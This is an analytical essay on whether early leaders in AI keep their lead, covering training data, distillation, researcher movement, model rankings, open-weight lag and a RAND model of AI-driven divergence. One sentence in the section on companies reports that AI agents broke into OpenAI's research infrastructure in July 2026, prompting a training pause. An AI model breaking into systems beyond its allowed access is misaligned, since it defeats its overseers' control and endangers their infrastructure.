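Contracts also limit how much training data developers get from their customers. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default, although those customers do some of the most valuable work. In 2025, Anthropic began training on the chats of consumers who didn't opt out. The customers who bring in the most revenue may therefore contribute the least training data, so a developer's revenue can grow without a matching growth in its data. Developers can still learn from sales and complaints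 where their models fall short, but competitors can learn some of this by talking to the same customers.

No developer has published an experiment like the one at Cliqz, with the same model trained on different amounts of customer data. Without one, the best guess is that usage data helps most with product design and unusual tasks, and less with a model's general ability. Hagiu and Wright likewise argue in the policy article *Data-enabled learning* that network effects from data are usually weaker and less likely to lock customers in than ordinary network effects, such as those that keep people on the messaging service their friends use.

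### The open web is closing

Websites are closing more of their text to AI developers. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that in about a year, websites' rules for crawlers had put off limits roughly 5 percent of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and more than 28 percent of the text from its most important sources. In July 2025 the internet company Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. A developer that copied the web in 2022 still has text that is now closed to newcomers, though this advantage shrinks as the copy ages.

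Google has a further advantage because it runs the largest search engine. Publishers lose little by refusing most AI crawlers, but in 2025 they couldn't keep their pages out of Google's AI summaries without also harming how those pages appeared in ordinary search results. This resembles Prüfer and Schottmüller's case of a company that uses one market to enter another.

AI companies can buy some of the data that the open web no longer provides. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI would pay News Corp, the newspaper's owner, more than $250 million over five years. Reddit licensed its users' posts to both Google and OpenAI. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. The judge had ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was allowed, so Anthropic could lawfully train on books it bought. It had also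 bought and scanned millions of books.

A Mercatus Center essay, *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, concludes from the free and commercial sources available that data doesn't currently keep newcomers out. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) lists control over training data among the ways large technology companies could exclude them. Prices support the Mercatus Center's view for well-funded developers and Corrigan's for everyone else. Anthropic's settlement equalled about 15 percent of its compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, but a settlement of that size would have ruined most start-ups. Licences also needn't be exclusive. Reddit earns more by selling to several developers than to one, so licensing spreads data among rich companies, though poor ones still can't afford it.

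### Making data with compute

Developers increasingly produce their own training data. In the simplest method, a model rewrites existing text or writes new examples, and a later model learns from them. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed that models trained only on their predecessors' output gradually lose rare cases and eventually produce nonsense. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) found that this doesn't happen when developers keep the original human text and add the artificial text to it, which is closer to actual practice.

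A training environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a software project with a fault in it, where the model attempts a task many times and a program checks whether it succeeded. The developer then adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training of this kind, without any human-written solutions, raised one of its models' scores on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 percent. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year.

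These methods weaken the advantage of having the most users, because a company with no customers can still build an environment. They also make a lead in compute more valuable, since the model needs chips for every attempt. They work best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Human judgments remain important for tasks such as advising a patient or editing a novel, and a large customer base may still be a good way to get them.

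### Learning from the leader's answers

A follower can also get data from the leader through distillation, by training its own model on the stronger model's answers. This takes less compute than learning by trial and error because the stronger model has already found an approach that works. In DeepSeek's paper, a medium-sized model trained by trial and error solved 47 percent of the competition problems, while a model of the same size trained on answers from DeepSeek's best model solved 72.6 percent.

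Copying doesn't always work so well. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style but much less of its knowledge. Distillation seems to work better when the follower's model already has the basic knowledge and needs to learn how to use it, such as by reasoning in steps.

Distillation weakens a data lead because the leader's answers reflect what it learned from its users, so the follower gets part of that benefit without having the users. Lei, Chen and Sen (2024) measured a similar effect at a Chinese search engine that had been using the market leader's search suggestions to help produce its own. They randomly assigned more than 2.3 million users to versions with and without the leader's suggestions. Klein and colleagues report that removing these suggestions reduced clicks on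 the smaller company's suggestions by 4.6 percent. The smaller company's algorithm could adjust to the loss, so this figure reflects the value of the leader's data after that adjustment.

Leading developers have tried to stop distillation. Their terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage among other grounds. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that accusation, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved the three companies' models.

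These defences can slow copying but probably can't stop it, because a company that sells answers has to show them to its customers. The company could keep its best model private instead, but it would give up the revenue that pays for the next one.

### Why researchers gather where the chips are

Leads in talent compound too, because researchers who want to work on large models are drawn to companies with large amounts of compute. In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the people he was recruiting asked for as many chips and as few subordinates as possible. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that the share of new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to almost 70 percent in 2020. Better pay explains some of this rise, but universities had also fallen far behind in equipment.

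Employers with more compute can also afford to pay researchers more. A researcher who finds a way to train models with 5 percent less compute saves $500 million a year for a company that spends $10 billion a year on compute, and $5 million for one that spends $100 million. The same person is therefore worth a hundred times as much to the larger company. This helps explain the very high pay of recent years. The New York Times reported that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years, and The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025.

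Well-known researchers then attract money. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion within a few months with about ten employees and no product. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in 2025 before it had released anything. Investors could judge these companies only by their founders' earlier work. Merton described a very similar pattern in science.

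### Why they leave

The people who attracted that money had left the leader. Prüfer and Schottmüller worry about data because it stays behind when a rival poaches a company's engineers. Departing researchers aren't supposed to take documents or code, but they still remember which experiments failed. California, where several of the largest developers are based, doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor.

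Anthropic began this way in 2021, when a group of researchers left OpenAI to found it. Google's 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. All eight of its authors had left Google by 2023, and most of them founded companies. Leaders can sometimes buy people back. In 2024, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a deal with one of those companies, Character.AI, that brought back its co-founder Noam Shazeer. Small companies can also lose people to the leaders as quickly as they gained them. Thinking Machines lost one co-founder to Meta in October 2025 and two more to OpenAI in January 2026.

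Having more compute doesn't guarantee that a lab keeps its staff. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that 80 percent of Anthropic's employees were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, even though OpenAI had more compute. Some of that difference may reflect OpenAI's larger staff. But Meta kept the smallest share of the four despite its huge data centres and record offers, and half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026. Researchers also care about a company's purpose, its management and what their shares might be worth.

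AI researchers move between countries less than news about famous recruits suggests. MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy, tracked researchers whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference. Among roughly the top fifth, the share working in the United States fell from 59 percent in 2019 to 42 percent in 2022, while the share working in China rose from 11 to 28 percent. Yet a 2025 follow-up by the Carnegie Endowment found that of 100 leading Chinese researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions. China's gain must therefore have come mostly from training new researchers and keeping them. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work. A country that trains enough people can build a strong research community without winning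 back those who emigrated.

### Which is closer to Merton's process?

A lead in talent does compound. Good researchers go where other good researchers and the best equipment are, their reputation brings in money, and the money pays for more of both. Usage data has a feedback loop too, but its measured returns diminish quickly, and a follower can close part of the gap by hiring contractors, building training environments or copying the leader's answers. In the growth equation, the data loop seems to have an exponent well below 1, though the evidence comes mainly from search engines.

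Even so, talent isn't a better foundation than data for an entrenched company, because a developer keeps its records of use but its researchers can leave and take their reputations with them. Merton expected gifted young scientists to avoid places where famous seniors would overshadow them, and AI researchers have an even stronger reason to leave, since investors may give them a billion dollars to start a new company. The employment records that Li, Zheng and colleagues studied show the same combination of concentration and turnover. Talent therefore compounds most clearly for individual researchers and for the small group of companies they move between. People outside that group don't gain much from the turnover, because a well-known researcher who leaves OpenAI can raise money in weeks, while an equally able one who never worked there doesn't have that reputation.

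## Have the early leaders in AI kept their lead?

OpenAI had the leading language model in 2020, and at the end of 2026 it still has one of the strongest. But it has lost first place several times since 2024, and Anthropic now earns more. If its early advantage had compounded strongly, OpenAI should be further ahead by now. Instead, a few well-funded companies keep overtaking each other, with everyone else some months behind.

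### Who has had the best model?

OpenAI's early leads lasted longer than its later ones. It released GPT-3 in June 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and GPT-4 had no clear equal for about a year, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. Google might have ended OpenAI's lead sooner. In April 2022 it reported better results than GPT-3's from a model called PaLM, but it didn't open PaLM to outside developers until 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and won the customers.

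Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, put OpenAI, Google and xAI in the lead in early 2025 (*State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report*, 2025). xAI was then only about two years old.

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table tracks the top position from April 2025 to March 2026, using scores that Epoch AI estimated in spring 2026.

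| In front from | Model | Developer | Score | Days until another developer went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.3 | 84 |
| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | 147.4 | 29 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 103 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.5 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 | 70 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 156.6 | 14 |
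| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 | at least 49 |

OpenAI led for 257 of the 323 days between the first and last dates, or about 80 percent, and regained first place after each loss, so the early leader did better than the frequent changes suggest. But most of the margins are too small to be reliable. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-5.2 Pro, 150.2 to 162.8, includes the scores of both Gemini models.

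Release dates alone can also change which company leads. Suppose three equally strong companies each release a model every three months, staggered a month apart, and each new model is slightly better than any already on the market. Each company would lead for one month in every three, although none had gained on the others. Frequent changes of leader are therefore good evidence that the top companies are close together, but not that an outsider could join them.

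In mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 ranked first and second in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then took first place on Epoch AI's index with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Lee found that Astra set a record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 stayed ahead in software engineering, by 167 to 164 (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

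The lead changed three more times that autumn. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its own index and Astra at 57. A day later, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported a score of 59 for Google's model, though only selected users could try it. By 11 November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, which Bogaart and colleagues report scored 174 on Epoch AI's index. It was the strongest public model in early December.

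A lead in AI models can disappear within months, as Google's did in 2026. After Gemini 3.1 Pro topped Epoch AI's index in February, Google released no new large proprietary model for more than seven months. By the end of September, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30 on Artificial Analysis' index, while Astra scored 53. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's next large model matched Astra's score. Google had lost its place at the top during the pause, but it still had the chips, money and researchers to catch up with a single release. A start-up that fell this far behind would probably have lost its investors.

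### Revenue and users

Reliable figures for market share are difficult to obtain, according to *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimates that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent and Google's from 7 to 21 percent. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its estimates should be read with some caution, but later revenue figures moved in the same direction. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion at the end of 2025, about two-thirds of its combined total with Anthropic. By August 2026 its share of that total had fallen to about 38 percent, even though its revenue had roughly doubled.

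ChatGPT's share of use has also fallen. Similarweb, a company that estimates internet traffic, put ChatGPT at about 87 percent of visits to AI chatbot websites in January 2025 and about 65 percent a year later. The share of Google's Gemini rose from about 6 percent to more than 21 percent. These figures leave out mobile apps and the AI that Google builds into its search engine, so they probably understate Google's share.

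Menlo also estimates that the combined share of business spending held by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rose from 69 percent in 2023 to 88 percent in 2025. OpenAI lost almost half of its share over that period, but the companies outside these three lost more than half of theirs.

### Can newcomers still join the leaders?

The leaders in AI can keep changing places while it becomes harder for anyone else to catch up with them. The OECD finds that companies have "repeatedly contested" the technological lead in AI models, while compute, data and skills remain strongly concentrated. Nvidia had about 90 percent of the market for graphics chips in 2023, and three companies had 74 percent of the cloud market. The five largest American technology companies invested $400 billion in 2025 and are forecast to invest $660 billion in 2026.

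According to the OECD, the number of developers offering language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The number of models rose from 22 to 453, and prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80 percent. The OECD also tracks the price–quality frontier, which consists of the highest-quality models at each price. The number of developers that have reached it rose from two to eight in three years, and developers usually stay there for only a few months.

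But a developer can reach this frontier with a cheap model far weaker than the best. If one company sells the strongest model for $10 and another sells a mediocre one for 10 cents, both are on the frontier as long as nobody offers a better model for 10 cents. The rise from two to eight is good for customers, but it is little evidence that a newcomer can build a model as strong as the leaders'.

Only four companies have held first place in the rankings described here since 2023: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Of these, only xAI was founded after ChatGPT launched. In late October 2026, the five highest-scoring models on Artificial Analysis' index all came from Anthropic or OpenAI.

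The companies that arrived late mostly had a lot of money from outside AI. Elon Musk was already one of the world's richest people when he founded xAI. Meta, which had fallen back after its early Llama models, used its advertising profits to rebuild. Its Muse Spark model scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, less than three points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. Amazon has income from its retail and cloud businesses. Anthropic started earlier and without a parent company, but its founders came from OpenAI, and Amazon and Google invested heavily in it.

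But money alone isn't enough to reach the front or stay there. Amazon has had plenty of money throughout, yet its best open-weight model trails the frontier by about half a year, and xAI reached the top and then slipped. There are too few cases to say how much money a newcomer needs, but it's hard to find one that got to the front without a fortune, a rich parent company or founders from a leading developer.

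The best evidence against a lasting lead is that the Chinese developers got close to the leaders with far less compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 86 times as much compute to train Grok 4 as the start-up Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than seven months after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher, at 148.2. Followers benefit from distillation and from methods that others have published, and the estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but the gap is so large that the estimate could be far off and Grok 4 would still have used much more compute.

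Even these developers had wealthy backers. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba, one of China's largest companies, develops the Qwen models and was also a major investor in Moonshot. There has been more turnover among developers of open-weight models than at the top of the field. A timeline of important open-weight models in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists only Meta and the French start-up Mistral for 2023. Neither appears after July 2024, and almost every later entry is Chinese.

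So the leading group has become hard to enter without outside wealth, but the group a few months behind is still fairly open. The OECD expects the risks to competition to grow, because concentrated inputs and first-mover advantages could reinforce each other. The spending figures make this forecast plausible.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most of the companies trying to catch up release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so these models' lag behind the leading ones roughly measures how long a lead lasts.

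*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points on Artificial Analysis's scale for comparing models over time. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days (about three months) earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days (about six months) earlier. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

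The size of the lead depends on when it is measured. Kimi's lag was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot released the model's weights. It then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. An estimate made on release day is therefore shorter than an average over the year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists average lags of about three months in October 2025 and about four months in May 2026.

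Researchers don't agree on whether the lag is shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimates that it fell from about ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 separate tests, finds that the lag was smallest in January 2025. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and the much stronger R1 in January 2025, so the trend depends heavily on which model an analyst starts from. Raschka's figures show no clear direction. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, R1 was 130 days behind, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

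Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extrapolated a shrinking gap to the date it would reach zero. Raschka happened to publish his estimate of 93 days on that date.

### Why the true lag may be longer

Developers can train on questions that are already public, or on very similar ones, which raises scores more than ability. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The gap between the best closed and open-weight models also grew, from 3 points to 12, when Artificial Analysis changed its index in October 2026 so that 60 percent of it rested on questions or answers that developers couldn't see. Artificial Analysis also made the tests harder and added more science, so familiarity with the old questions may explain only part of the change.

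An overall score can also hide a weakness in one area. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67 percent on one test of work in a computer terminal, the highest of any model. On a version of the test built around scientific research, it scored 34 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent.

In cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute ran its own tests on two slightly older models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Both estimates are longer than Raschka's three months for the best model overall.

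Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two years before, so a four-month lag now represents nearly twice the gap in ability that it used to.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) converts open models' lag behind closed ones into the length of the tasks that each can complete. With a lag of 4.4 months, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open models can. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, considers this difference small because either kind of model can do a job of under eight hours. But a customer who wants a whole day's work done without supervision may choose a model based on that difference.

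In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert suggests that closed developers could widen their lead by training directly on feedback from their users. He expects open models to do well in repetitive, automated tasks instead. If he is right, followers could grow their business but still miss the revenue that pays for the next generation of leading models.

### Models the public can't use

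All these rankings leave out unreleased models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some staff want to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out dangerous hacking abilities. As a result, Astra entered the rankings later than it might have.

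Not every unreleased model is a great leap, however. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic's staff were using heavily in August 2026. Anthropic called it a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, but a smaller step than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to its Mythos model earlier that year. Mills's sources described the situation three months later, after breakthroughs that had surprised the companies' researchers, so the hidden gap had probably grown.

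Counting private models changes the followers' position more than the leaders'. Anthropic and OpenAI both have private models stronger than their public ones, and outsiders can't tell which company's are better, so there is no reason to think their private ranking is more settled than the public one. But if the leaders' private models are four months ahead of their public ones, Kimi K3.1 Pro is about seven months behind the frontier instead of three. Moonshot presumably has unreleased models too, and Artificial Analysis had tested Kimi K3.1 Pro at least eight days before Moonshot published its weights.

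Besides losing revenue, a developer that keeps a model private risks letting a rival with a weaker product take the market in the meantime, as Google's experience with PaLM illustrates. It can reduce both problems by giving a few chosen companies access, as Anthropic did with its Mythos models for cybersecurity reasons. The OECD warns that this can give those companies an unfair advantage over their competitors. Limiting access would also slow followers, who can't distil a model they aren't allowed to use.

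## Could AI that speeds up AI research make a lead permanent?

A company leading in AI normally depends on customers, investors and chip suppliers to turn its lead into a better model, and the lead shrinks along the way. AI that does AI research would shorten this loop, because a company's best model would help build the next one even if nobody outside the company used it. Researchers call the extreme case, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little human help, recursive self-improvement.

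Automated research would also weaken two things that help followers catch up. An AI model can't leave to start a rival company, as a famous researcher can, and nobody can copy the answers of a model that its owner uses only in-house. However, leaders also sell their research tools, so a follower that pays for a leader's programming agent gets some of the same benefit, perhaps a few months late. A lead would become permanent only if the leader kept gaining more speed from its models than its rivals gained from the models they could build, buy or copy.

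AI that speeds up AI research could in theory make a lead permanent. Evidence up to early December 2026 suggests that AI is already speeding up research at some leading companies, but it doesn't show that the benefit stays with one of them.

### A model of two economies

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, gives the most explicit account of when such a lead would last. It models two economies, a leader and a follower, in a future where AI can do any job that a person can. Three gaps separate them: how much better the leader's AI works (the technology gap, Δx), how much more widely the leader uses AI (the deployment gap, Δz), and how much more capacity the leader has to run it (the hardware gap, Δh). Sytsma measures these gaps in logarithms, so 0 means that the two economies are level, 0.69 means that the leader is ahead by a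 factor of two, and 1.39 by a factor of four.

When there is plenty of hardware, the first two gaps change like this:

yearly change in Δx = λx·Δx + β·Δz

yearly change in Δz = ρ·Δx + λz·Δz

The leader also starts with a boost that fades after 3 to 24 months. After that, the feedback between the gaps determines what happens.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How fast the technology gap closes by itself (negative) or feeds on itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
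| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use of AI speeds up improvement, through experience and data | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology speeds up deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much higher income speeds up the building of hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

If λx is −0.14, for example, copying and catch-up investment halve the technology gap about every five years when nothing else affects it.

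Suppose that both λx and λz are negative, so that each gap would close if left alone. The leader still pulls away if

βρ > λxλz

To see why, suppose the deployment gap stays at 1. The technology gap then settles at β divided by the size of λx, where the push from deployment balances the pull toward equality. In the same way, a technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of ρ divided by the size of λz. Going once around the loop therefore multiplies a gap by βρ/(λxλz). If that factor is more than 1, the gap grows. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel, and it can happen without AI that improves itself.

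Hardware becomes scarce when the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap. The leader then can't run all the AI it would like to, and it learns only from what it can run. In the first equation, Δh replaces Δz. The hardware gap has its own equation, in which Δy is the gap in income:

yearly change in Δh = μ·Δy + λh·Δh

If investment responds quickly to productivity, Δy equals Δx + Δh, and the leader pulls away if

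βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Better technology now has to raise income, and that income has to pay for hardware, before the leader gains more experience. This loop is usually weaker, because μ is at most 0.1 while ρ can be as high as 1. But scarce hardware doesn't always help the follower, since the richer economy can build hardware faster.

### Three cases

Sytsma illustrates the model with several imagined futures. In the "scaling wall", every advantage fades quickly and experience adds little. In the "development flywheel", advantages also fade fairly quickly, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The "stable gap" lies between them. Putting Sytsma's values into the two conditions gives these results:

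| Case | Plenty of hardware: βρ against λxλz | Result | Scarce hardware: βμ against λx(λh + μ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625 | Converges | 0.0005 against 0.06 | Converges |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225 | Diverges | 0.01 against 0.015 | Converges |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04 | Diverges | 0.09 against 0.02 | Diverges |

The flywheel multiplies a gap by about 20 on each trip around the loop when hardware is plentiful, while the scaling wall shrinks it to 8 percent of its size. By these equations, the flywheel would eventually double the logarithmic gap every year with plentiful hardware, and about every four and a half years with scarce hardware. Each doubling squares the ratio between the leader and a follower, so a leader that was twice as far along would be four times as far along after one doubling and sixteen times after two.

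In the stable gap, the outcome depends on hardware alone. When hardware is scarce, the follower still converges on the leader, but the most persistent part of the gap takes about 32 years to halve. A lead that is mathematically temporary can therefore last for as long as anyone is planning.

Sytsma also includes an "intelligence explosion", in which λx is positive because better AI directly speeds up the development of better AI. The product λxλz is then negative, so even the weakest feedback between technology and deployment exceeds it. The technology gap would grow even without feedback from deployment.

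### What the simulations can and can't tell us

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges above and ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. In about 20 percent of them, the two economies converged. In about half, the leader became at least a hundred times as rich as the follower, which would require its economy to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the rest, they diverged slowly, and the leader ended up 30 percent richer on average.

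The length of the head start made little difference to whether the gap grew. With fast investment, extending it from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 percent, but the share that converged stayed at about a fifth. In this model, a longer head start makes the final gap larger, but whether a gap remains depends on the feedback.

Self-reinforcing technology was present in 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Most of the remaining 4 percent reached it by reinvesting income in hardware, and only two runs reached it through the flywheel alone. Flywheels usually run short of hardware as deployment grows, and reinvestment then has to supply it.

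The early leader pulled away in 80 percent of the simulations, but that share depends on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so it is not the probability that a leader pulls away in reality. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made about 62 percent of the draws positive, and the model is built so that the leader pulls away whenever λx is positive. The follower caught up in slightly more than half of the remaining runs. If the range had stopped at zero, the follower would have caught up in most simulations.

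About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx. Given the 96 percent figure, roughly 78 percent of those runs reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others. So self-reinforcing technology makes extreme dominance far more likely within the model. The simulations contain no evidence about how often technology reinforces itself in the real world.

Much depends on the upper limit of 0.50, which Sytsma derives from an estimate that AI software improves by about 1.4 logarithmic units a year, equivalent to doubling the available compute every six months. If automated research made this four times as fast, the leader would gain an extra 4.2 units a year. Sytsma assumes that half of this progress matters for quality and that a quarter of the gain stays with the leader after rivals have copied what they can, which leaves about 0.53.

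But this estimate is an amount added to the gap each year, whereas λx multiplies the existing gap. The two are the same only when the gap is exactly 1, meaning the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. When the gap is 5, a λx of 0.5 adds 2.5 units a year, almost five times what the estimate supports. A steady yearly gain is a real advantage, but with enough copying the gap would level off, whereas a gap that grows in proportion to its size would not.

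The estimate also assumes that only the leader has automated its research. If the follower does so a year later, much of the difference disappears.

### Acting early

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. A broad policy of denial, which restricts the leader's access to chips and its ability to expand, prevented the hundredfold gap in 68 percent of runs without self-reinforcing technology but in only 6 percent of runs with it. A stronger version raised these figures to 93 and 12 percent. Limiting the use of the leader's AI in other countries was much less effective.

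The policies worked better when they started earlier. With self-reinforcing technology, the strong version of denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if the follower acted while the lead was still small. This is the most useful practical result in the report, but acting early is difficult because Sytsma's imagined futures all look the same while the initial boost lasts. A follower that waits to find out which future it is in will lose some of its best opportunities, but acting sooner may mean fighting a lead that would have faded anyway.

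The poor results against self-reinforcing technology are again partly due to the chosen numbers. Even the strong version of denial lowers λx by only 0.06, and λx can be as high as 0.50, so the policy can rarely make it negative. A policy that spread the leader's methods much faster might work better.

### From economies to companies

Sytsma's model describes rival economies, and its results don't transfer easily to rival companies. Unlike an economy, a company can raise most of its budget from outside investors or lose its best researchers to a nearby competitor. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue while spending much less on cloud computing, and it now rents a data centre from another competitor. The model doesn't directly represent these ways of catching up, and it also leaves out most trade. The United States could therefore pull far ahead of other countries while its AI companies kept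 overtaking one another.

Sytsma also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that its owners can reliably control it. OpenAI has already had trouble with control. In July 2026 it discovered that AI agents had broken into its research infrastructure, and it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. A leader whose AI is harder to control may have to slow down when a follower with weaker models doesn't.

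Even so, the distinction between a positive and a negative λx is useful for companies because it directs attention to whether a better model makes a company improve faster than its rivals, which researchers can try to measure.

### How much research does AI already do?

Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress at the research organisation Forethought, divides the feedback loop into three steps in *Updates from METR report* (2026), a post on recent evidence. A better model has to supply more research labour, the extra labour has to increase the total research effort, and the extra effort has to produce a better model. A weakness in any step would weaken the whole loop.

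The evidence for the first step looks strong. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. Before June, OpenAI's agents had worked fewer hours in total than its research staff. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay.

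A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its main results. In October, agents working without human help completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users.

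These figures come from tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so the rise could exaggerate the agents' improvement if researchers have learned which jobs agents do well, or understate it if they now hand over harder jobs. OpenAI's September report also found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' work, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view in November that "humans are still central to AI development".

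### Why more labour may not mean as much more progress

Suppose a research project takes ten days, six for writing code and four for running experiments. If agents cut the coding to one day, the project takes five days and research goes twice as fast. If they then cut the coding to nothing, the project still takes four days. Any further speedup has to come from faster experiments or from needing fewer of them, and experiments use compute.

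OpenAI warned in September that the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks, and that compute may limit progress more as other obstacles disappear. Its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but the company's compute had also grown a lot, so the increase can't all be due to AI agents.

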